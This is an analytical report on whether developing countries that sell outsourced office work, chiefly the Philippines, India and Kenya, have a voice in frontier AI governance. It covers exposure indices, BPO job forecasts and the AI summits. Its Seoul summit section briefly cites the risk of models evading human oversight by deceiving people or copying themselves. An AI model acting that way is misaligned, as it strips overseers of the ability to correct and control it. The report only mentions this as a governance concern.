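# Do countries exposed to AI automation get a voice in frontier AI governance?

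## What exposure to automation and a voice in AI governance mean

Several developing countries earn a good part of their foreign income by doing office work for clients abroad. Their workers answer customers' calls, process insurance claims and payrolls, write routine software and take freelance jobs online. The Philippines, India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Kenya, Egypt, South Africa and Costa Rica sell such work, on very different scales. Artificial intelligence (AI) can do a growing share of it. The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, come from a few companies, most of them in the United States and China. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, said that countries with advanced AI sectors had mostly shaped the rules for AI, while "the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say" in their design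 (*UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026).

That sentence is not true as it stands on the usual economic measure of exposure. *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a staff note of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies in highly exposed occupations, against 40 percent in emerging market economies and 26 percent in low-income countries, because rich countries have more desk jobs. The ITU wrote of "consequences", which is broader and vaguer than exposure. Its claim is easier to defend for countries that earn part of their income by selling exposed work abroad, and for them the national averages are a poor guide.

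### How economists measure exposure

Most measures begin by splitting jobs into tasks. The usual list is O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes what American workers do. A rater (an expert, a worker or, increasingly, an AI model) then judges each task. In the most cited version, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a team led from OpenAI asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. A task scores 1 if a general AI system can do this alone, ½ if it would also need extra software, integration or image understanding, and 0 if it cannot. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, applied the same test to 18,796 pairings of task and occupation, with the AI agents of 2026 in mind. They weighted each score by the share of working time the task takes up:

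exposure of an occupation = sum over its tasks of (share of working time × task score)

To get from occupations to a country, one weights again, by the number of people in each occupation.

A hypothetical country has 100 workers. Ten are call-centre agents, who spend 50 percent of their time on routine written questions (score 1), 30 percent updating records inside a client's own systems (score 0.5) and 20 percent on disputes that need a person throughout (score 0). Weighting each score by time gives them an exposure of 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65. Another ten are lawyers, who spend 50 percent of their time summarising documents (score 1), 30 percent searching a client's closed archive (score 0.5) and 20 percent in court (score 0), so their exposure is also 0.65. The other 80 workers farm or build and score 0, which makes the national average 0.13.

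The two office jobs have the same score but quite different prospects. To distinguish such cases, Cazzaniga and colleagues added a measure of complementarity, which is how likely AI is to help a worker in an exposed job rather than replace them. It is based on the skill a job needs and its social, ethical and physical setting. Judges are highly exposed because AI handles text well, but few societies would let a machine give rulings unsupervised. Clerks are also highly exposed and have much less of this protection. Telemarketers are the note's main example of workers AI could replace.

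| Invented occupation | Workers | Exposure | Complementarity | Likelier effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre agents | 10 | 0.65 | Low | Fewer agents for the same calls |
| Lawyers | 10 | 0.65 | High | More cases per lawyer |
| Farm and building workers | 80 | 0 | Of little relevance | Little direct change |

The IMF note classifies each occupation as "high" or "low" on each measure, depending on which side of the median it falls, and then counts the workers instead of averaging scores. Its percentages are therefore only relative. In advanced economies, 60 percent of workers are in exposed jobs, including 33 percent whose jobs also have low complementarity, which makes them more easily replaced. The corresponding figures are 40 and 24 percent in emerging markets, and 26 and 18 percent in low-income countries. Poorer countries thus have a smaller share of workers in exposed jobs,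 but a larger share of those workers are in jobs with low complementarity.

Some of the arithmetic depends on choices that data cannot settle. One, as Mouchel and colleagues stress, is the weight of ½ given to tasks that need further software. The invented agents score 0.50 if that weight is 0 and 0.80 if it is 1. In the real index, this choice alone determines whether the count of exposed workers is above or below the 2023 count.

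Countries that export services face a worse problem. The invented agents count exactly as much as the lawyers, even if the agents work for foreign clients and bring in most of the country's export income. Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledge that their approach ignores trade links between countries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025) has the same problem with business process outsourcing (BPO), the running of services such as customer support or payroll for foreign clients. It found that BPO had the highest proportion of jobs at risk of any sector, but the sector employs too few Filipinos to change the national figure much. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) points out that O*NET also has no separate category for the data workers, many of them in poorer countries, whose labour goes into AI models.

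### Why a high score does not predict unemployment

An exposure score measures AI's potential to do a list of existing tasks. Employers may not save money by replacing people where wages are low and the system is expensive to install. Where they do save money, cheaper service can bring in more customers, and employment may hold up or grow. The scores can also miss job losses, because work can disappear without being automated. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the International Labour Organization, gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who lost their work because offices stopped using typewriters, and warns against using the scores to forecast job losses.

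AI adoption has also been uneven. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) found that AI use in developing economies is largely confined to a small professional group. This is some comfort for a country whose office workers serve local customers, but less for one that exports office work, since a client in a rich country can install a chatbot and end the contract however little AI the supplier's country uses.

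The evidence on actual jobs is mixed. Lund and colleagues describe an American study by Dominski and Lee (2025), in which a 10-point rise in an occupation's exposure went with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. They also cite Frank and colleagues (2025), who found that no single score predicts unemployment risk well. In a panel of countries, *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports faster employment growth in the more exposed occupations. A test for displacement in the same data found signs of it, though the ordinary business cycle could also produce that result.

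Exposure scores also vary with the AI model that assigns them. Lund and colleagues report that when Yin and colleagues (2026) gave the 2023 rubric to three newer AI models, average exposure differed between the models by a factor of 3.6. It seems fair to treat a high score as a sign that work may change a good deal, but not as proof that anyone has lost a job.

### Who makes the rules for frontier AI

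Frontier AI governance covers the laws, agreements, standards, tests and company commitments that shape how developers build, release and supply the most capable models. No single body is in charge of it. Governments pass laws, set conditions on what they buy and make agreements with one another. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sorts uses of AI by risk and puts strict duties on the riskier ones. Groups of governments issue declarations and, more rarely, treaties. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention was the first binding treaty on AI. Standards organisations write technical specifications. Companies decide what to test and when to release, and a few of the largest share safety practices through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

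Decisions about frontier AI can affect people whose governments have no say in them. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols and be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it. People in Manila or Nairobi might have used models built under its rules, but their governments had no part in passing or vetoing the bill.

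A national law also applies only within the country's borders, while a company can sell its model almost anywhere. The UN AI Advisory Body, a group of experts convened by the Secretary-General, judged in *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024) that leading companies often have more direct influence over how people use AI than most countries acting alone. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, said in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that technology companies have a reason to cooperate with governments in large markets but less need to cooperate with small countries. A government can therefore attend every UN meeting on AI and still have no way to reach the people who decide whether to release a model.

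### Four levels of voice

The weakest form of voice is being present. Every government could attend the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Signing a text is a stronger form because it commits a government to something, though others may have written the text. For example, a country can adopt the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, after its members have written them. A government has more influence if it helps to draft a text or set the agenda, as El Salvador's ambassador to the UN could when she co-chaired the Geneva dialogue with Estonia's. The strongest form is a vote or veto that can change the result. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council, for example, can block a resolution alone.

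These levels describe a country's place inside a forum, and forums differ in what they can decide. Every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, but a resolution cannot oblige a company to delay releasing a model. A place on a drafting committee may give a country more influence than a vote if developers will follow the text.

Attendance alone is weak evidence of influence, because a delegation can attend a meeting without affecting its outcome. Better evidence would be a request on record, a draft that changed afterwards, and some reason to think that others would not have made the change anyway. In the consultations before the Geneva dialogue, according to the ITU, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, data and computing power) first, while most other groups put safety first. Later texts will show which priority prevailed, but it will still take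 some work to establish whose pressure mattered.

A country's absence from AI governance talks is more informative than its presence, because an absent country misses the exchange of information and the early bargaining over the agenda. The UN AI Advisory Body saw signs of this in 2024, when it found that subjects important to some regions, including capacity-building, access to computing power and the governance of training data, seldom reached the agendas of the major initiatives. It also doubted that inviting more countries to endorse a finished text would bring representation quickly or broadly enough.

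### The count of seven and 118

The usual figure for how many countries take part in international AI governance comes from the same report. The UN AI Advisory Body checked which of the 193 UN member states were party to each of seven international initiatives outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven, while 118 countries were party to none.

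The sample consisted of the following:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second (2024)

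The seven countries in all of them are the members of the G7. Because the sample included a G7 statement, no other country could have been in all seven, so that count reflects the choice of sample more than the state of the world. The count of 118 is more informative. Those countries include 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western group. Not all of them had little AI of their own, since the UN AI Advisory Body noted in a presentation that nine ranked among the top 60 AI nations.

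The count mostly measures endorsement. A country was "party" to a text if it had endorsed it, and only the Council of Europe entry measured participation in drafting. The Advisory Body left out regional initiatives and the UN's own texts, which are UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024. The count also doesn't cover national laws, technical standards, chip export rules and company policies, where much of the power lies. The 118 countries don't closely match those that sell exposed work. At least three of the eight were never among the 118, because India and South Africa belong to the G20 and Costa Rica to the OECD.

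The UN's press release nonetheless paired the figure with a warning that AI's effects could fall on most people "without their having any say", a much stronger claim than a count of signatures can support. UNCTAD repeated the count in 2025, with slightly different names for some of the texts (a G7 leaders' statement in place of the ministers' one), and noted that many of the absent countries supply services AI depends on, such as content moderation. UNCTAD took its numbers from the Advisory Body, so its count is not independent confirmation.

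The count ends in mid-2024, so it is now a historical baseline. The Advisory Body expected its analysis to be out of date "within months". The Geneva dialogue has since offered a seat to all 193 member states, including the 118.

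## Which countries sell the work that AI can do

India sells the most outsourced office work, followed by the Philippines, and a growing number of smaller countries compete with them. In July 2026 the Philippine industry cut its growth targets. Its trade association, the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), said clients were taking longer to commit, partly because they could now also choose South Africa, Egypt, Poland, Vietnam, Colombia or Costa Rica (Cruz, 2026, *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets*).

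Three of those rivals, South Africa, Egypt and Costa Rica, are among the eight countries this report follows from forum to forum. Kenya, Pakistan and Bangladesh are also included because they sell other kinds of work exposed to AI. Kenyans label and check data for AI developers, and many Pakistanis and Bangladeshis find foreign clients through online freelancing platforms. The choice is partly arbitrary. Vietnam or Colombia could have taken Costa Rica's place, though Poland could not, because it already votes on the European Union's AI rules. The eight also differ in international standing, since only three belong to the G20 or the OECD.

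| Country | Part in the trade | National exposure score (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Second-largest seller, mostly call centres: $40 billion and 1.9 million workers (2025); revenue equal to 8.2% of GDP and about 64% of services exports (2024) | 0.252 |
| India | Largest seller: IT services, back-office work and call centres | 0.217 |
| Egypt | Growing rival for outsourcing contracts | 0.254 |
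| South Africa | Growing rival for outsourcing contracts | – |
| Costa Rica | Growing rival for outsourcing contracts | 0.274 |
| Pakistan | Online freelancing and software | 0.225 |
| Bangladesh | Online freelancing and software | 0.218 |
| Kenya | Data work for AI developers, other online work | 0.199 |
| *For contrast:* United States | Largest buyer | 0.323 |
| *For contrast:* United Kingdom | Buyer | 0.329 |

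The scores come from *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which averaged the exposure of each occupation over all the workers in a country. A score of 0.252 doesn't mean that AI threatens a quarter of jobs. The dataset covers 141 countries, but not South Africa. Only the Philippine row includes revenue and jobs, so the table can't be used to rank the eight countries by how much they depend on foreign clients.

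The scores don't identify these countries either. Egypt scores slightly above the Philippines, and Pakistan above India, although India sells more outsourced services than any other country. Murugan and colleagues themselves exaggerate considerably when they write that a large share of the labour force in India and the Philippines is tied to call centres. The whole Philippine outsourcing industry employs under 4 percent of the country's workers. It matters because of the money it brings in from abroad, which headcounts don't measure.

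### Why rich countries score higher

Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks hold 61 percent of jobs in the United States and 14 percent in India. In the same dataset, that share accounts for about 91 percent of the variation in exposure between countries, so a country's score mostly reflects its share of desk jobs. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with usable data, including the Philippines (0.296 against 0.221), because more of them do clerical and sales work. In India and Pakistan, men are more exposed, because more of the women who work there are in farming and household businesses.

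The number of desk jobs in a poor country understates their economic value. Those 14 percent of Indian workers earn 30 percent of the country's total wages. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) point out in *Disruption without Dividend?* that office jobs in low- and lower-middle-income countries are few but make up a disproportionate share of the good ones, and that clerical work was many women's first route into decent employment in today's rich countries. AI could close that route before most people in poorer countries can use it.

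Gmyrek and colleagues, in a paper published by the ILO, estimate that about 32 percent of employment in high-income economies is in exposed occupations, against about 15 percent in low-income ones. Most of the difference is in jobs that AI might automate. Jobs in which AI is more likely to assist the worker are spread more evenly, but workers need an internet connection to benefit, and in the countries studied some 67 million of the 442 million workers in such jobs have none. Nearly every shop assistant in Poland is online, compared with 4.3 percent in Guinea-Bissau. Workers in the automatable office jobs are mostly online even in poor countries, so the researchers conclude that job losses may arrive there sooner than productivity gains.

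*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) makes a different correction. Most indices give a task the same score everywhere, but Garg and colleagues had an AI model judge 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 economies, taking account of local conditions and of all automation, including ordinary software and robots. In low-income countries, 43 percent of the judgements changed from "exposed" to "not exposed" when local conditions replaced American ones, compared with 7 percent in high-income countries. Poorer countries thus had fewer exposed tasks, but the technology would replace the worker in a larger share of them. An AI model's judgements about work in 124 economies warrant some caution, but the adjusted scores predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed scores in 11 of the 12 countries where Garg and colleagues could test this.

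This discount probably should not apply to exporters. On their account, a lack of machinery and digital records, or a reliance on local knowledge and personal trust, protects tasks in poor countries. But a call centre in Cebu that handles billing questions for an American phone company works inside the client's digital systems, so American conditions are probably the right ones to use for that kind of work.

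American clients also have a large say in whether this work is automated. North America accounts for about 70 percent of the market for Philippine outsourcing, according to IBPAP figures that Cucio and Hennig cite. In People Matters' *Generative AI puts Philippines BPO jobs under pressure*, Paul Quintos of the University of the Philippines describes "immense pressure from foreign clients to adopt AI". A supplier that refuses may lose the contract to one in India that agrees.

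Murugan and colleagues calculated this second-hand exposure for remittances, the money that migrants send home. Based on its own workforce, Tajikistan is in the 21st percentile of exposure. When they counted the income that Tajiks earn in Russia and other more exposed economies, its exposure rose to a level typical of the 75th percentile. They did not calculate it for outsourcing, but the same reasoning applies. The Philippines would be an interesting case because its two largest sources of foreign exchange, remittances and outsourcing, both depend on employers abroad.

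If the work does go, these countries have less money to help the people who lose their jobs. Adjusted for local prices, the average white-collar wage is $7,778 a month in the United States and $1,740 in India, a rough guide to the difference in what workers can save and governments can tax. The Philippine government has promised to retrain more than 300,000 outsourcing workers, roughly one in six. Its social security system pays unemployment benefit to people who lose their jobs to "labor-saving devices". Cucio and Hennig point out that heavier use of this benefit, and more retraining, would have to come out of the budget, and that the self-employed have little protection.

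### What the Philippines stands to lose

For their IMF study, Cucio and Hennig matched existing scores for exposure and complementarity to the Philippine labour force survey of October 2022. The survey has 183,602 observations, about 80,000 of them people in work, and sorts jobs into 436 occupations. The results were as follows:

- 22 percent of workers had high exposure and high complementarity (teachers, managers, lawyers)
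- 14 percent had high exposure and low complementarity (customer service staff, secretaries, accountants)
- 64 percent had low exposure (farm workers, builders, cleaners)

About a third of workers were highly exposed to AI, and about 60 percent of those were in jobs where AI is more likely to help them than replace them. Outsourcing was the sector most at risk because 73 percent of workers in the statistical category that covers it are contact-centre clerks, who are highly exposed to AI and less likely to be helped by it.

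Most countries publish employment data for only about 40 broad occupations. When Cucio and Hennig reran their calculation for the Philippines with data this coarse, the exposed share hardly changed, rising from 36 to 37 percent, but the share at risk of replacement nearly doubled, from 14 to 27 percent. Any comparison with other countries has to use the coarser figure. On that basis, the Philippines, at 27 percent, is well above other emerging economies in Asia, at 18 percent, and about level with the region's rich ones, at 26 percent.

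Cucio and Hennig also assume that Filipinos do the same tasks as Americans with the same job title. They think this makes their estimates too low, since jobs in developing countries often involve more routine work. Gmyrek and colleagues, who used skills surveys from 46 countries, think standard scores are too high for such countries, because workers there do less of the analysis that generative AI is good at assisting. Both objections could be right, because a Filipino clerk whose job is more routine than the American version may have less to gain from AI and more to lose.

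The estimate that newspapers quote most is the ILO's, which found that 27.2 percent of the Philippine workforce, or about 12.7 million people, are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, as reported in BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026). The ILO's later *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) puts Singapore first in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations with 42.2 percent and the Philippines second with 28.1, contrary to BusinessWorld's headline. Only 3.6 percent of Philippine jobs, or about 1.7 million, were in the ILO's highest category, where the risk of replacement is greatest. The clerical jobs that the ILO lists in this category include typists, data-entry clerks and payroll clerks, but not contact-centre clerks. The ILO's figures cover Philippine office work as a whole, so they don't measure the exposure of the export industry.

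The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors the region's economies, reports that outsourcing and IT services employed 1.8 million Filipinos in 2024 and had revenue of $38 billion. It attributes 83 percent of that revenue and 89 percent of the jobs to contact centres, so a worker outside the contact centres brought in about two-thirds more revenue on average than a worker inside them. The official plan is to move into better-paid work that is also less exposed to automation, such as data analysis and health services, but that move is far from complete.

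Estimates of the industry's revenue as a share of GDP vary. AMRO's figure is 8.2 percent for 2024, Cucio and Hennig give both 7.4 and 8.1 percent for 2023, and People Matters reports about 10 percent. The industry's actual contribution to GDP is smaller, because GDP counts only value added, which is revenue minus what firms buy from other firms. It is still large enough for a bad year in outsourcing to hurt the whole country.

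### How revenue can grow while jobs shrink

In its 2022 plan, the Philippine industry aimed for revenue of $59 billion and 2.5 million workers by 2028. In July 2026, IBPAP (2026) replaced these targets with ranges of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion and 1.85 million to 2.14 million workers. Cruz also gives IBPAP's forecasts for the years between. The last column below shows revenue divided by workers.

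| Year | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40.0 billion | 1.90 million | $21,050 |
| 2026, forecast | $42.3 billion | 1.96 million | $21,580 |
| 2027, forecast | $45.3 billion | 1.99 million | $22,760 |
| 2028, low case | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,410 |
| 2028, high case | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, old target | $59.0 billion | 2.50 million | $23,600 |

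The number of workers equals revenue divided by revenue per worker, so employment falls whenever revenue per worker grows faster than revenue. In the low case, revenue rises by 8 percent between 2025 and 2028 while revenue per worker rises by 11 percent, and the industry loses 50,000 jobs, or 2.6 percent. To keep all 1.9 million workers at $23,410 in revenue per worker, the industry would need about $44.5 billion in revenue, $1.2 billion more than the low case provides. In the high case, revenue rises by 26 percent, much faster than revenue per worker, and the industry adds 240,000 jobs.

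AI can reduce the number of call-centre agents needed without taking over any agent's whole job. Murugan and colleagues cite an experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI assistant helped call-centre staff resolve 15 percent more issues per hour. At that rate, 87 agents can do the work of 100 if the number of calls stays the same, and the centre needs 15 percent more calls to keep all 100 busy.

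IBPAP describes its new outlook as a shift "from capacity to capability", meaning fewer workers who each earn more. The last column gives little support for this. Revenue per worker in 2028 is almost the same in the new high case as in the 2022 target, and slightly lower in the low case. So the new outlook is mainly for a smaller industry, with about the same revenue per worker as in the old plan. An 11 percent rise over three years is about 3.6 percent a year, and since the figures are in current dollars, inflation could account for much of that.

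Cruz reports that the low case also allows for policies that deter investors, a shortage of skilled workers and poor infrastructure, so it isn't a forecast of jobs lost to AI alone. Comparing it with 2025 understates the decline it implies. If the forecast for 2027 comes true, reaching the low case would then mean losing $2 billion of revenue and 140,000 jobs in a single year.

The contact-centre association, which is separate from IBPAP, says AI is already letting its members charge more. In Manila Bulletin's *Philippines weaponizes GenAI to snatch market share from India's BPOs* (2026), it forecasts that revenue per employee will rise 6 to 11 percent this year, from 1.23 million pesos to between 1.30 and 1.36 million. But its own totals of 2.20 trillion pesos in revenue and 1.73 million workers give about 1.27 million pesos per employee, only 2 percent more than the same calculation gives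 for 2025.

### India's outsourcing firms and their young recruits

According to the same association, average revenue per employee is about 1.85 million pesos in India, about 50% more than in the Philippines. The association attributes the difference to automation, but a different mix of services might explain part of it.

The best recent evidence on jobs is regional. In a presentation on South Asia, where India is by far the largest economy, the World Bank (2026) reports that rapid adoption of AI in outsourcing coincided with both a surge in exports and job losses among younger workers of upper-middle skill. Across exposed jobs, experienced workers became more productive and entry-level hiring weakened. This resembles the Philippine low case, in which exports rise and some jobs disappear, but it has already happened. The evidence is only a correlation, though the surge in exports suggests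 that weak foreign demand did not cause the job losses.

India's large IT services companies built their business on hiring engineering graduates in bulk and training them in routine coding, testing and maintenance. Those graduates are a fairly good match for the World Bank's description of the workers who lost out. However, its finding covers outsourcing across a region and doesn't include how many graduates the big Indian firms hired in 2026, which would be a better guide to the graduates' prospects than any exposure score.

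The World Bank also offers a more hopeful view of South Asia. Its *South Asia Development Update* argues that the region may be well placed because AI could raise productivity in more of its exposed jobs than it could replace. Between January 2023 and March 2025, the share of the region's job advertisements related to AI rose from 2.9 to 6.5 percent, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*. But that share doesn't show how many openings there are for beginners. Cucio and Hennig describe earlier research on India by Copestake and colleagues (2023), who found that jobs using AI paid considerably better but went to a small group of people with the right skills, in particular industries and places. Job losses were mainly in older firms that did not adopt AI. An Indian company may therefore have good reason to adopt AI quickly, even if new graduates would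 be worse off.

### Data work in Kenya, freelancing in Pakistan and Bangladesh

Kenya has the lowest exposure score of the seven countries that have one, because so many Kenyans farm. The score barely reflects the work of the young people in Nairobi who label images, rate chatbot answers and filter out violent material for AI developers. Unusually, AI both creates demand for their work and threatens it. Philippine firms hope to move some of their call-centre staff into similar jobs as "AI trainers".

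Data work can be short-lived. People Matters interviewed a former content writer in the Philippines, identified as Lisa, whose employer had her edit AI-written text, which taught the system the company's style. The company laid her off after eight months. "We trained the AI that displaced us," she said. One case proves little about Kenya, but it shows why growth in data work is weak evidence of lasting employment, since the client may stop needing people once the model has learned from them.

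Freelancers are easier to study, because online platforms record each job. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023), cited by Cucio and Hennig, found that after ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in writing-related work got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less. Demirci and colleagues (2025), cited by Gmyrek and colleagues, estimated that advertisements for writing, coding and other tasks that AI can automate fell by 21 percent relative to those for more manual work. Demand rose for skills that complement AI, so the damage was concentrated in particular trades.

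These studies cover whole platforms, and the effect on Pakistani and Bangladeshi freelancers depends on their trade. Translators and writers of simple web copy are more at risk than people who set up AI tools for clients. Freelancers in both countries share a disadvantage compared with call-centre staff, because a client who switches to AI can stop posting jobs without dismissing anyone, paying severance or notifying a ministry. The lost income never appears as a layoff. The World Bank has also warned that Bangladesh's low readiness for AI leaves its young workforce vulnerable, according to The Daily Star's *Bangladesh’s low AI readiness puts young workforce at risk*.

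### Net hiring and the missing first job

The Philippine outsourcing industry cites its continued growth as a reason for optimism. IBPAP expects the industry to employ 60,000 more workers in 2026 than in 2025. Zapanta reports in *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift* that IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, said in July that AI had affected some entry-level jobs, but that member firms had been able to redeploy those employees and "we have not really seen it scale yet". Foreign companies are still opening offices in the country. Concentrix, for example, has announced a site in Quezon City with 4,000 jobs.

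But critics point out that beginners can suffer even when an industry grows. Suppose a firm has 1,000 agents, 300 leave in a year, and it hires 330. The next year it uses AI for some of the simpler work, only 200 agents leave, and it hires 230. The firm grows by 30 people each year, but it has 100 fewer openings for newcomers in the second. IBPAP publishes headcount, which would show only the steady growth.

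*AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* (2026), a Manila Times column, reports a similar account from a worker called Jose. He said that his employer had automated routine performance reports from about 2022, stopped hiring from outside and moved staff between departments. By 2025, he said, half his department had gone, and the company recorded the losses as redundancies without mentioning automation. According to the column, the Philippines produces about 850,000 graduates a year, and nobody has published employment figures by age for its outsourcing industry. In the United States, where such data exist, employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent from its 2022 peak, while older developers have gained jobs.

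The closest thing to Philippine data by age comes from the ILO. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of people aged 15 to 24 in the most exposed clerical jobs fell sharply in the Philippines and Thailand, though not in Vietnam. This partly supports the critics, but the share of all Philippine workers in highly exposed jobs dropped during 2023, which is early for AI to have had much effect, and youth unemployment stayed at 6.9 percent that year. The ILO suggests that changes in hiring or in young people's choices about education may explain the decline. Its list of the most exposed jobs also leaves out contact-centre clerks.

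Slower job growth in the industry as a whole is not clear evidence of automation either. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* reports that employment growth fell from 8.2 percent in 2023 to 4.4 percent in 2025, and presents this as growth without jobs. But revenue growth fell from 9.2 to 5 percent over the same period, so the gap between the two narrowed from 1 percentage point to 0.6. Up to 2025, employment grew more slowly mainly because revenue did. In the forecasts, the gap widens. Nearshore Americas gives revenue growth of 5.3 percent and employment growth of 3.6 percent for 2026. On IBPAP's figures for 2027, revenue would grow by about 7 percent and employment by only 1.5 percent.

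Official records of layoffs may miss some job losses and wrongly attribute others to AI. Philippine employers can put staff on "floating status" for up to six months, during which they remain employees but have no work. Such workers may still count as employed. Former employees of one outsourcing firm, TTEC, allege that it did this to at least 1,500 people after the American phone company Verizon ended a contract. Quintos also warns of "AI washing", where a company that is short of business blames job cuts on AI because it sounds like progress. The TTEC case could easily be mistaken for automation, but the complaint concerns a lost client.

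The 2026 evidence contradicts the prediction that AI would already have emptied the call centres. Philippine outsourcing employs more people than it did before ChatGPT, and the industry expects to employ still more by the end of the year. The evidence on beginners is weaker, but a squeeze on entry-level jobs seems more likely than not. Findings from several places point to one, and the World Bank's finding for South Asia is hard to reconcile with the claim that firms simply redeploy everyone. It won't be clear how much of the squeeze is due to AI until firms publish hires and departures by age and length of service, which few have a reason to do. IBPAP expects the industry to add just 30,000 workers in 2027, so even a modest shortfall would mean that it had begun to shrink.

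## The AI summits and the bodies they created

Since November 2023, governments and the leading AI companies have met at four international AI summits, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. These were the most prominent occasions where countries that sell office work could have raised how AI may affect that work. The summits have no founding treaty or permanent staff. The host picks the theme, invites the guests and circulates a non-binding declaration, and each government decides whether to sign it.

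| Summit | Signatories of the main text | Of the eight countries | What the text contains on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | India, Kenya, Philippines | The word "employment", once |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | None | Nothing specific |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | India, Kenya, Philippines | A sentence on retraining |
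| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | India, Kenya, South Africa | One of six priorities, and a plan for job observatories |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Egypt, India, Kenya, Philippines | A short section on skills and retraining |

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government kept the first summit small. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined a year later. China, the United States, India, Kenya and the Philippines all took part. Britain ran the preparations and, according to an account given to the UK Parliament, sought the views of hundreds of British stakeholders and pressed the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies.

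The Bletchley signatories were mainly worried about frontier models. They expressed special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the possibility that people could lose control of systems whose abilities nobody fully understands. "Employment" appears once, in a list of areas where AI is already in use. In the next paragraph, the signatories add that AI also poses risks in those areas, but they don't describe any. They also promised to widen their cooperation to more countries and to support policies that help poorer countries build AI skills.

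The list also limits which of the eight countries could be among the 118 that the UN AI Advisory Body counted as outside all seven initiatives. Kenya and the Philippines were not among them, because both had joined the Bletchley Declaration, one of the seven. Only Bangladesh, Egypt and Pakistan could have been.

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the Seoul summit, which held separate sessions for leaders and ministers. At the leaders' virtual session, ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent on the science of AI safety. The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ministers met the next day, and 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all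 three texts. India, Kenya and the Philippines signed only the ministers' statement. The Philippines sent its secretary for information and communications technology, Ivan John Uy, according to *DICT Philippines Participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The division mattered because the leaders' statement of intent contained the plan for a lasting institution, an international network of government bodies that study and test AI. The signatories wanted to build the network "among key partners", and none of the eight countries was present when they agreed on it. They also promised to include a wide range of participants in later discussions of AI governance, on the grounds that AI would affect every state.

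The ministers' statement described two kinds of severe risk in some detail: models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers planned to work with companies on thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be severe without extra safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They also accepted a growing role in promoting outside tests of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". This matters for the United States, but Kenya and the Philippines have no frontier developers whose models could be tested. A companion sentence on managing the risks of models available within each country does apply to them, but it gives them a role only after a model has been built.

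On jobs, the ministers welcomed "collaborative efforts to explore measures" for retraining workers, to raise innovation and productivity. The sentence appears in a paragraph otherwise about energy use and low-power chips. It doesn't seem like a response to anything a country with 1.9 million outsourcing workers might have asked for.

### Paris put jobs on the agenda without the main buyers

France and India chaired the Paris summit together in February 2025, and people from more than 100 countries attended. It dealt with work more directly than any other summit. One of the six priorities in its final statement is to encourage uses of AI that improve "the future of work and labour markets" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The signatories also saw a need for a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, working conditions and training. Such a network could be quite useful to countries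 that export office work, since companies rarely publish who they hire and who leaves, as the Philippine case showed. But the signatories didn't set a budget or a date for the network, or require employers to supply data.

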